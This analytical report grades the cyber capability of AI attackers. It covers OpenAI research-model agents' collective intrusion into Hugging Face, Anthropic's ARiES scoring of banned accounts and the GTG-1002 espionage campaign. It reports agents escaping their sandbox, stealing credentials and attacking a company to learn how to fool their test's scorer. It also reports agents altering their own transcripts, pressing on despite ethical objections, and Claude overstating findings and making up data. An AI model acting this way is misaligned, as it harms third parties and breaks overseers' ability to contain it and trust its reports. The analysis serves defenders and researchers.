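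An analyst can use this to grade the two models separately, but the 5% figure is not evidence that Sol was less able. Neither report gives the number of agents that OpenAI launched with each model, so an analyst cannot calculate what proportion of the Sol agents joined in or made progress. It is also hard to credit an agent with a technique when it may have read the instructions on the message board.

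### Where the three records differ

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Victim | Developer of the models | Outside investigators |
| Main material | Recovered commands and its own platform logs | Its infrastructure logs and the agents' transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts; over 70,000 messages and files |
| Attacker | One agent | Agents running on two models | About 700 agents, out of about 1,200 in contact |
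| Main motive | Stealing test solutions | Finding test solutions | Learning how the test was scored |
| Outcome | Limited internal data and five datasets accessed | Objectives completed | No general way found to cheat the test |

#### One agent or hundreds

Hugging Face's timeline refers throughout to "the agent". skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes its opening, which describes "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models". Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents communicating on the main message board and about 700 taking part in the attack. Hundreds of agents sharing a launchpad and a pool of stolen credentials could easily look like one attacker to Hugging Face.

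Wijk and colleagues' count of 700 includes agents that clearly supported the intrusion without being intruders in the ordinary sense, for example by searching the internet for exposed credentials. If the 700 agents had produced all 17,600 actions, each would have performed only about 25 on average. That is very little for agents whose transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so most of their work probably never appeared in Hugging Face's logs.

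A grader needs to know whether one agent or a group carried out the intrusion, because a group's success may depend on its members sharing what they find rather than on what any one of them can do alone. Wijk and colleagues trace the exposed credentials and the first disclosure of secrets to an agent called 38148c. A different agent, JAN183411, ran the first command on a production worker about 11 hours later, by which time hundreds of agents were working on the problem. OpenAI's report credits a single instance of the research model with the "principal" chain of compromise, but its timeline doesn't identify individual agents, so a reader cannot check which steps that instance performed.

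Evidence from Wijk and colleagues suggests that the capability floor for one agent is lower than what the group achieved together, but it is unclear how much lower. An agent that reads about a working method on a message board has no reason to rediscover it, so its log doesn't show whether it could have found the method alone.

#### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to ExploitGym, which fits the five datasets they accessed. OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour in much the same way. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' written reasoning, concluded instead that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

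The agents had little use for the answers, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that records of other models' attempts, which might be on Hugging Face, would help them understand and fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

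To study motives, the investigators had a language model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. When it had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they note that an agent might want another agent's attempt for either reason. Their account is still better supported than Hugging Face's, because Hugging Face had to infer the motive from what the agents did and took.

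#### Whether the agents succeeded

OpenAI writes that the agent collective "successfully completed its objectives". That is correct if the objective was to get into Hugging Face and take benchmark files. Wijk and colleagues judge the agents by their larger aim, a general way to get past the ExploitGym scorer, and find that they had not achieved it by 13 July. Agents searched Hugging Face's network for a connection to their own tasks but found none, and the coordinator that had assigned the search stopped pursuing it.

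Most of the agents in the attack also stopped early. Many, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, at around 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them. It is not known what they would have done with more time.

An analyst can accept both judgements by grading the steps separately. The agents gained administrator-level access, which counts as a success regardless of what followed. They were much less successful at working out whether the access would help them. They spent days attacking a company because of a check that did not exist, but this mistaken belief about a hidden scorer is weak evidence of how well or badly they can hack.

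Some techniques are missing from the log because agents chose not to use them. One agent with access to an email account considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for it. It asked for consent on the message board and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering. The log therefore contains almost no evidence about how well these agents can deceive people by email. Ethical objections rarely stopped the hacking, though. One agent that continued reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," and over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack.

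### How the outside investigators worked

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, but no payment. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These later turned out to cover only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that used the main message board and supplied the nearly 1,200 transcripts it found, some of which were in the earlier set.

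The investigators then tested whether the larger collection was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to identify the agent that wrote each one. They found the likely author of 99 and the exact action behind 93. They concluded that the collection included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and a little over 90% of the activity itself. A victim could not run this check because it would have no second record to compare with the first.

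The collection was far too large for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. This was awkward because Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it summarised a plainly malicious act without making clear that the act was malicious or deceptive. In another it left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for a while. The investigators saw no sign that Sol lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

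Such errors affect some findings more than others. Anyone with the data can check the number of messages on the board with a short program. The reported number of agents in the attack, and even more so the description of their motives, depends on how a language model interpreted very long transcripts. Hugging Face's reconstruction has a similar weakness, although the company could compare its model's interpretation with the logs of its own machines.

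OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning and withheld some figures, including details of the agents' budgets. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the cases they flag, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The missing budget details still matter to a grader, who needs to know how much computing each success took.

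The investigators also had an interest in staying on good terms with the company. They acknowledge considering whether a critical report would discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and say this influenced some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI had a more obvious conflict of interest in its own report, since it was describing its own failure. However, it hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings and published details that reflect badly on it, such as the fact that the test continued after an alert in June.

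### How far the logs can be trusted

The transcripts were incomplete. The agents' computing environments sometimes reset, which erased recent activity, and some transcripts ended too early. The investigators estimate that resets removed about 3–4% of the agents' activity after they reached the message board. Some agents also communicated through other channels. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had altered some of the transcripts, so even a developer's own log can't be assumed to be accurate.

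The transcripts also didn't record when each agent performed each action, only roughly when it started and finished. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the largest error was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to establish that the attack grew rapidly on 11 July, but may not be accurate enough to determine which of two agents made a discovery first if both made it within the same hour.

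Investigators can check the records against one another to some extent. OpenAI puts the first disclosure of Hugging Face's secrets at 04:38 on 11 July, and Wijk and colleagues put it at about 04:40. For the first command on a production worker, their times are 16:07 and about 16:00. This agreement is reassuring, but the accounts are not fully independent, because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from the two companies' timelines. The accounts also differ in places. OpenAI reports that the agent found 14 valid Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues report two.

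The evidence is strongest for the steps inside Hugging Face, because they left traces on machines belonging to different companies. The only evidence of what the agents were thinking comes from OpenAI's transcripts. Repeating the episode would help settle how far a single agent could get without the others. Neither Hugging Face nor the outside investigators could do this, because OpenAI deactivated the research model after the incident. OpenAI says its own researchers can't use the model either.

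## Rating the Hugging Face intrusion on the human scales

*The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, puts OpenAI's models at the highest level of autonomy in the company's AIM3 framework because they carried out an attack from start to finish by themselves. This rating reflects how little help the agents needed, so a clumsy attacker that needed no help would get the same one. The grades below on the STIX, Defense Science Board and RAND scales are illustrations based on the published accounts, and another analyst could reasonably reach different ones.

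### Choosing what to grade

An analyst first has to decide what counts as the attacker. It could be a single agent, such as 38148c, which found the exposed credentials, or the collective of about 700 agents. It could also be the whole package of model, harness and computing power, since that is what somebody else would need to get similar results.

The choice matters because the group could do things that no member could do alone. The agents were trying to learn how their test's scorer worked, but an agent shuts down when it submits its answer, before the scorer runs. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents near the end of their budgets left scripts behind that would report to the message board when the scorer ran. A lone agent, however skilled, would have had no other agent to report to. Other successes seem to belong to individuals. On 9 July, two agents each gained full control of the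 virtual machine around their sandbox, and OpenAI reports that the later one did so independently.

Computing power and the harness also affected what the agents did. OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers get, and it found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they could work longer. In a later test, its production harness and instructions reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This is a change in propensity, and the model might be just as capable in the production harness even though its logs would contain much less for an analyst to grade.

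### The procedure and the skill profile

Once the analyst has chosen the unit, the grading can go as follows:

1. List the skills that the intrusion called for.
2. Attach evidence from the logs to each skill, and leave the skill blank if there is none.
3. Grade each skill separately against what human professionals do.
4. State a level of confidence in each grade.
5. Record what made the work easier, such as a password that somebody had left in public.

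In the table, "competent" means about as good as a working penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their systems. "Strong" means closer to a specialist, and "weak" means below what a penetration tester's employer would accept. The confidence levels apply to the collective's grades. The grades for a single agent are less certain, because agents could copy each other's work from the message board.

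| Skill | The collective | One research-model agent | Confidence | What made it easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Strong | Strong | High | Earlier practice on the same package service |
| Building tools | Competent, sometimes strong | Competent | Medium | Large computing budgets |
| Lateral movement | Competent | Competent | Medium | A shared credential with too many permissions |
| Operational security | Weak in practice | Weak in practice | Low as a measure of ability | Slow response by both companies |
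| Planning | Competent on single steps, weak overall | Competent on single steps | Medium | Plenty of time to explore |
| Coordination | Competent | Blank | Medium | A shared message board |
| Recovery from failure | Strong at finding alternatives, weak at remembering | Competent | Medium | Cheap retries |

### The evidence behind the grades

The evidence is strongest for the agents' skill at finding flaws. OpenAI describes four previously unknown flaws in Artifactory that agents exploited between 26 June and 13 July. They had practice, though, because agents in training had already used a weakness in Artifactory to reach the internet in May, and OpenAI trained the research model during that period. So these agents could clearly find new flaws in Artifactory, but it's less clear that they would do as well on an unfamiliar product.

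The flaws in Hugging Face's own software are weaker evidence. Netragard's *AI Didn't Go Rogue* (2026), a critique from a company that sells penetration tests, points out that the flaw the agents used to read files from the server resembled one that had been public for ten months. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI huggingface attack*, an analysis of traces the agents left in public repositories, found that a human researcher had been experimenting on Hugging Face with a way of running code similar to the agents'. People had also reported weaknesses of this kind to Hugging Face, which had only partly fixed them. The agents may have learned from the researcher's experiments, but nobody has established that they did.

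Much of the evidence about tools comes from HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026). HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, recovered 510 files from two public repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen data. The uploads cover about eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July. They include four separate command-and-control systems, programs that send orders to compromised machines and collect the results. Some of the encryption was sound, but one tool was an eight-line credential thief with almost no error handling. The tools seem to have improved over time. *Further public evidence* describes early scripts that left readable text behind and later ones that, despite a few minor weaknesses, accepted only signed orders and encrypted their output.

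HiddenLayer warns against inferring the most an attacker can do from its tools, because the tools varied so much in quality within one day. That is a good reason not to base an overall grade on the best tool. But if the agents wrote that tool themselves, their skill at building tools is at least high enough to produce it.

The agents' lateral movement was fast, although perhaps not as fast as OpenAI's figure of under 13 hours suggests. Netragard's timeline, which draws on Hugging Face's, has them running code on a worker six hours earlier, which would make the total more than 18 hours. HiddenLayer found three independent routes to full control of a host machine, so the agents did not depend on one lucky opening. But Netragard attributes the speed of the final step to a shared credential with the highest level of permission, which seems right, so "competent" is a safer grade than "strong".

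The agents' operational security was inconsistent. They encrypted the secrets they stole but not their routine status messages, which gave HiddenLayer most of the internal system names in its report. They also left a working cloud credential in a public repository for several hours. Netragard reports that they enrolled 181 devices in Hugging Face's private network, where a skilled human would have wanted one or two. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* describes a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which found that the agents had also left encryption keys behind.

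The agents planned single steps better than they planned the campaign. Agent 49903 considered a risky experiment on the scorer shortly before it submitted its answer. It was more than 90% confident in the group's existing method and put the chance of ruining its own task above 10%, so it deleted the script. That was sensible given what it believed, but the whole campaign depended on the mistaken belief in a hidden scorer. HiddenLayer, which had only the files, also saw a purpose in each action but no coherent strategy.

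There is plenty of evidence about coordination, most of it from the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with one coordinator. The agents also invented rules for sharing equipment, including "hold" and "veto" messages. In one case, a file disappeared while the agent responsible for it was unresponsive. Another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file from its own copy. In a less orderly case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal and then went ahead.

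On 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another, and agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. At least 19 had published keys by the end of the day, though at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. The group also wasted effort. HiddenLayer found that agents had written the same procedure for logging in to a cluster at least three times. A human team working this way would be functional but badly organised.

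The agents recovered well when something blocked them. When Hugging Face rejected some of their requests as coming from bots on an OpenAI server, the agents looked for workarounds and eventually sent requests through the Modal sandbox. Netragard's own timeline shows the agents switching to other network tools whenever a channel stopped working, which contradicts its claim that AI doesn't adapt to blocks the way a human does.

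The agents were worse at keeping track of what had already worked. According to iTnews, the post-mortem found that they kept repeating successful actions, probably because parallel copies lost track of one another. After Hugging Face shut them out, one agent mistook the error message for a sign of overload and decided to wait. Another correctly told the board that its credential was no longer valid.

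### How much help the agents had

The agents worked under unusually favourable conditions. The usual safeguards were off, so the grades don't describe what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI's cyber filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. The agents also benefited from credentials that users had exposed and a Modal sandbox that required no login.

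For most of the campaign, the agents faced little active opposition. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report as an account of missed warnings. The earliest came around 26 May, when an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Hugging Face's system detected the attack while it was under way, but Netragard quotes the company's admission that the system failed to rate the alert as critical and notify the on-call team.

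OpenAI writes that the agents successfully attacked "hardened production environments". That description is generous for Hugging Face, given the partly fixed weakness and the over-powerful credential. A grader who accepts the word "hardened" will credit the agents with more skill for the same steps.

The size of the clean-up is not evidence of skill either. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to iTnews. The work took longer because the agents had scattered harmless code from hacking exercises around the network, and this code looked like rootkits (malware that hides deep inside a system). When staff couldn't tell which they had found, they rebuilt the machine.

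### Placing the intrusion on the three scales

| Scale | One research-model agent | The collective | Model, harness and computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIX | Expert at finding flaws, lower on operational security | Expert to innovator | Same as the collective, because STIX records resources separately |
| Defense Science Board | Tier III | Tier III to IV | Tier IV, for a user who can afford as many agents |
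| RAND | About OC2 | About OC3 | Unclear without the cost |

In STIX, an "advanced" attacker can write tools for publicly known flaws, and an "expert" can look for unknown ones. An agent that found a new flaw in Artifactory would be an expert by that test. But the expert level also requires very good operational security. An analyst who applied this requirement strictly would have to rate the agent lower, which would hide its best skill. So even the scale closest to measuring pure skill is based on the assumption that several skills go together. The "innovator" level describes organised teams of professionals who discover new flaws, which fits the collective better than any one agent.

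On the Defense Science Board's scale, the ability to discover new flaws puts an agent in Tier III, and the collective's size and organisation give it a fair claim to Tier IV. The rating also depends on which model is graded. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent took part in the same intrusion, but reproducing another agent's technique on a Hugging Face worker would, on its own, put it in Tier I or II.

The agents' attempts to tamper with software do not justify Tier V, even though the top levels of both scales involve tampering with products. The agents got Artifactory to store a modified program under a trusted name, but OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems ran it. The agents also tried, without success, to change Hugging Face's source code. Both attempts fall far short of a state corrupting a manufacturer's equipment.

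RAND's scale is the hardest to apply. OC2 is roughly what one capable professional can do in several weeks with up to $10,000, and OC3 is roughly what ten experienced professionals can do in several months with up to $1 million. HiddenLayer thinks a human team would normally have spread the work of those eight and a half hours over weeks or months. That fits OC3, but HiddenLayer offers no data for the estimate.

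Counting each agent as a person would give a staff of 700 and push the operation towards OC5, while counting the days it took would push it towards OC1. Neither count is much use, because nobody has measured how many human experts the agents were equivalent to. The cost would help grade the operation as a whole, but OpenAI withheld the details of the agents' budgets. RAND's higher levels also include spying and physical operations, and the logs contain no evidence of either.

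### Why the experts disagree

Experts have judged the intrusion very differently. OpenAI's first statement, quoted by iTnews, refers to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026), a blog post about Hugging Face's timeline of the same name, calls the attack "very sophisticated". The Cloud Security Alliance found brilliance mixed with repetition, incoherent text and poor operational security. Netragard says the agents had the knowledge of a mid-tier hacker but the discipline of a "first-week script kiddie", a beginner who runs other people's tools.

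| Author | Evidence that weighs most | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | New flaws, and the path through two companies' systems | Built the models and failed to contain them |
| Willison | The range of techniques in Hugging Face's timeline | Writes about AI models, with paying sponsors |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Behaviour that looked unlike a human intruder's | Led by the head of a security company |
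| Netragard | How familiar each technique was, and the number of actions | Sells penetration tests by humans |

OpenAI had the best view of the agents' escape, which Hugging Face could not see. It also had reasons to describe the attacker as formidable. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns that such a disclosure also serves as marketing for the model, and recommends treating the description as marketing until someone corroborates it. An exceptional attacker also makes a containment failure easier to excuse. Later checks by CrowdStrike and by Wijk and colleagues corroborate parts of the account, although Wijk and colleagues did not assess the extent of the break-in.

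Willison has the least obvious stake. He wrote on 28 July, when the main source was a timeline that described a single agent. He was impressed in large part by the variety of tricks, which later turned out to come from hundreds of agents. So his verdict is easier to defend for the whole group than for one agent.

Netragard, the harshest critic, labels almost every step "typical". Its argument from the number of actions is weaker, because it wrongly counts all 17,613 as actions inside Hugging Face. It also assumes that nobody had given the models any limits, but their instructions allowed them to use only the intended vulnerability. Yet Netragard accepts that finding the unknown flaw in Artifactory was "a real capability". OpenAI agrees with it on this skill, so their overall verdicts differ mostly because they weigh the other skills differently.

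The Cloud Security Alliance's verdict comes closest to a skill profile. Gadi Evron, chief executive of the security company Knostic, led the work, and *CSA CISO Community Releases Emergency Guidance* (2026) credits the expertise of more than 50 security leaders. iTnews reports that nearly 700 gave input. It is unclear from either figure how many of them examined any logs.

The Alliance and Netragard disagree even about a single act, the agents' use of Hugging Face's own platform to pass commands to the machines they had compromised. In its post-mortem, the Alliance calls this an inefficient route that no human would have taken. Netragard calls it standard practice and notes that the traffic would look like ordinary Hugging Face traffic. The same act could therefore lower the operational security grade or slightly raise it, depending on the expert.

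The incoherent text is also hard to interpret. The post-mortem describes thousands of lines of it in the logs and attributes them to leaks from the harness or faults in running the model. If so, they are poor evidence of the model's hacking skill. Human readers may also mistake shorthand for confusion. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often understood one another's messages immediately, even when the messages seemed to have too little context for anyone to follow.

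### Whether familiar techniques show little skill

SANS Internet Storm Center sums up a common view of the intrusion: "The techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not." Netragard goes further and argues that the models only reproduced what they had memorised from public security writing. If so, the intrusion would show good recall and a lot of computing power, but not much skill.

In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, agrees that the agent invented no wholly new method of hacking, but thinks its ability to combine several vulnerabilities stood out. Recorded Future makes much the same point about choosing and linking the steps. This is convincing because human penetration testers also learn their methods from published work, and their clients pay them to know which ones will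 work on an unfamiliar network. The Defense Science Board's Tier III requires new flaws, of which the agents found several, but not a new kind of technique.

The reply works better for the agents as a group than for any one agent. They assembled the attack without human help, but they helped one another a great deal, so we can't tell from the logs whether any one of them could have combined the steps alone.

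Autonomy also needs its own entry in the profile. None of the three human scales has a level for it, since a human attacker can act without direction from an AI company's staff, so Recorded Future's separate rating is useful. Raising the technical grade because no human took part would confuse how hard the steps were with who chose them.

### Whether carelessness shows inability

The agents may have been careless because they couldn't do better or because they had no reason to try. *Further public evidence* leans towards the second explanation. The agents gave their command-and-control scripts names that revealed what they were for, which is more common in hacking contests than in real attacks, so they may have thought they were in a contest. It also argues that current models can detect the minor weaknesses in the agents' encryption and that the agents didn't bother to check for them, but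 it warns that conclusions about the agents' psychology are subjective.

Wijk and colleagues found that when agents reasoned about concealing their actions, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. They therefore had little reason to remove evidence that investigators could use. The operational security grade fairly describes what the agents did, but defenders shouldn't rely on a similar model leaving as many traces if told to stay hidden.

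Some of the mistakes are harder to explain as indifference, because they hindered the agents' work. HiddenLayer found that an agent guessed file names one after another when a single directory listing would have shown them. It ran one exploit on six copies of the same system within six minutes and got the same result each time. It also shut down a program that was maintaining its access and started a new copy, while leaving duplicates running. None of this helped with the task, so these mistakes are better evidence of a real weakness than the unencrypted messages.

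HiddenLayer could not tell from the files whether the weakness came from limited memory, sandboxes that reset between runs, copies working in parallel or training that rewarded only the result. If the resets or the lack of coordination between copies caused it, a better harness might remove it without any change to the model. The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem similarly concedes that its observations may not hold once models and harnesses improve, or when experienced humans direct the agents.

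## What AI companies' records and captured logs show about attackers who use AI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without a human attacker. But criminals and spies who use AI usually choose the targets, instruct the model and decide what to do with the results, so a grader has to separate the model's contribution from the person's. The evidence comes mostly from AI companies' records of accounts they have banned and from session logs that attackers left where others could find them.

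### What a session log contains

Programming agents such as Claude Code keep a transcript on the machine where they run. According to *Claude Code Session Logs as a Forensic Artifact* (2026), each record includes the time, the type of message, the tool the agent used, the exact command and its full output. An investigator can use these records to separate what the user typed from what the agent did, which is rarely possible with a victim's logs. Users often give an agent broad permission at the start of a session and may not know everything it does afterwards, so an ingenious command in the transcript is not evidence that the user could have thought of it, or even noticed it.

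The transcript may also contain more than one person's work. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions that the security research group recovered from one attacker. The attacker had installed his agents on a server he had broken into, and the server's owner downloaded his working directory before cleaning up. But he had stolen the Claude installation from a software developer, and it still contained the developer's sessions on website design. OALABS sorted the sessions by date and worked out that the developer's machine was compromised on 2 February 2026 and that the attacker copied the installation two weeks later. Without this step, an analyst might have credited the attacker with the developer's skills.

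### How Anthropic scores an attacker

AI companies can examine many more attackers than anyone who has to wait for a captured server. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the sum of three parts:

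ARiES = threat + vulnerability + impact

| Part | Points | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of harmful intent, technical sophistication, threat intelligence about the user, attempts to evade detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the requested harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from safety classifiers, and investigators' view of the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

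"Vulnerability" here does not refer to flaws in the victim's software. Users who reach Claude through an API or a coding agent get the highest interface score because they can automate their actions.

Claude grades technical sophistication from the user's prompts and use of tools. The criteria are how much expertise the work requires, how skilled the operator is, whether the tools are custom-made or off the shelf, and how deep the capability goes. These criteria mix the person's skill with the model's. If a novice makes a vague request and the agent writes a custom exploit, the exploit could raise the grade even though the novice could not have written it.

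Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero on any one makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues add the parts instead, to catch cases in which one is missing. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The user has no harmful intent, so multiplying would give a risk of zero, but Anthropic would still want to know about the exploit. In another example, a criminal has built working malware but has no known victim yet.

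This scoring is a sensible way to decide which accounts to investigate, but the total is a poor measure of capability. An amateur with 5 points for threat, 35 for vulnerability and 30 for impact would get the same total, 70, as an expert with 35, 20 and 15. The amateur's score could also rise because a victim turned out to be a hospital, with no change in what the amateur or the model could do. Guru and colleagues say the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

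### What separates the high-risk accounts

For each account, Anthropic summarised the activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations across 482 techniques and sub-techniques. The analysis covers only some of the accounts Anthropic banned, because it needed cases with enough detail.

The number of techniques recorded for a user was a very weak indicator of skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) puts the average at about 16 for the least skilled users and about 20 for the most skilled. It attributes the small gap to AI doing technical work for users. That is plausible, but the count covers only what users did through Claude, so an expert who asks for help with one difficult exploit and does everything else by hand will have a low count.

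The number of techniques was also only weakly related to the risk score, with a correlation of 0.27 (where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). When Guru and colleagues removed sophistication from the score, its correlation with the remaining components was 0.28, so sophistication accounts for only about 8% of the variation in them. Removing it barely changed the ranking of the accounts, and the top six stayed in the same order.

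This doesn't show that an attacker's skill hardly matters, because the other components measure things like intent, interface and consequences, not how well the attack was done. Any errors in Claude's grades of sophistication would also tend to weaken the correlation, and Guru and colleagues don't report how often those grades agree with human analysts' grades.

The tasks users gave Claude after getting into a network were a better marker of a high score. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it for lateral movement. Those 54 averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The scoring method may explain part of this difference, because Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the activities they gave the highest risk weight.

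About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code. Users who stuck to the chat interface had much the same risk profile as those who used only coding agents, which is slightly surprising because the score gives extra points for using coding agents. Either those points are a small part of the total or the chat users scored higher on other factors.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The highest-scoring attacker in the study was GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected the group in mid-September 2025. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

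The group's operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Their harness divided each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude Code, and tracked the results. Claude found a flaw in at least one public-facing server, wrote an exploit for it, collected credentials inside the network and used them to reach other systems. It mainly used standard open-source penetration testing tools.

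Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main transitions, such as the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

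The estimate is based on the pace and volume of requests and the patterns of activity, so it measures Claude's share of the work by amount, not difficulty. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that building the harness was the hardest part and that people did it. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, likewise concludes that the attackers put their effort into connecting familiar tools to Claude. If so, people who did 10% of the work could deserve much more than 10% of the credit for the campaign.

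Klein also thinks the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, the team size RAND associates with OC3. But the estimate can't support an OC3 grade for Claude alone, because it describes what the operators, harness and model did together, and Klein doesn't say how long the ten people would have needed.

#### False claims of success

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Irregular says slowed the campaign.

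These errors belong in Claude's skill profile because an attacker who can't tell a working password from a useless one will waste time and may attract attention. They also mean that an investigator shouldn't treat the model's statement that it has gained administrator access as proof that it did. The output of the command that used the access is much better evidence. Human reviewers also filtered out mistakes that would have stayed in the operation if Claude had been working alone, so the campaign's success rate can't be treated as Claude's own.

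#### Why 30 techniques looked ordinary

Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques across 13 tactics in GTG-1002's activity. The median account had 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had profiles comparable to GTG-1002's and several low-risk accounts had more than 30 techniques. A count can include the use of a stolen credential and the copying of data without showing that the same agent did both, decided by itself how to get from one to the other, and did it against several targets at once. ATT&CK has no technique for that kind of coordination.

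GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 on ARiES, which requires full marks on all three parts. Guru and colleagues attribute the score mainly to the way the group had Claude chain the stages of the attack. Chaining was what made the campaign unusual, but it may not be the main reason for the score. A state-backed group with clear hostile intent and government victims would earn many of the points however it used the model. The formula also doesn't seem to measure chaining directly, except perhaps under the model's capacity to enable harm.

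A capability grade based on the technical criteria of the Defense Science Board's scale would put a group that relies on public tools near the bottom, in Tier I or II, unless the flaws it exploited were new. But the group's organisation and resources point to a higher tier. The number 100 doesn't help a reader choose between these tiers because it was not meant to measure how difficult the hacking was.

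#### What outsiders could check

Anthropic's report did not include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file signatures that other defenders can look for on their own networks. In a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop, British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that this left defenders nothing to act on, and that existing products could already detect the techniques. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research groups.

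Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, welcomed the disclosure but noted that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people intervened or how reliable the output was. Indicators such as internet addresses can help a company find out whether the group attacked it, but they would not answer these questions, which matter more for grading. Working out how much the AI did and how much people did requires prompts, samples of code and a record of failures.

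Anthropic has since become somewhat more open. Its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, includes indicators for several other groups, but outsiders still have to rely on the company's own account of what the users asked for and what Claude did.

### How much the user's skill matters

Captured logs provide a check that does not depend on the AI company. Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, studied prompt histories and other files from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake. Talos calls the collection "a significant corpus" but gives numbers only for individual cases. One case has 64 sessions, and another has two very long sessions in which the agent took more than 4,200 actions.

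Talos's analysts read the prompts, standing instructions, code and output, and judged each person's skill from them. In several cases they rated the ability to run an operation separately from the ability to write software:

| Case | Operating skill | Software skill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk email sender | Intermediate to advanced | Novice to intermediate | A working platform with persistent faults |
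| Credential thief | Intermediate | Novice to intermediate | Data from 54 targets, from a list of 9,180 hosts |
| Cryptocurrency miner | Intermediate | Novice to intermediate | Up to 582 machines mining at once |

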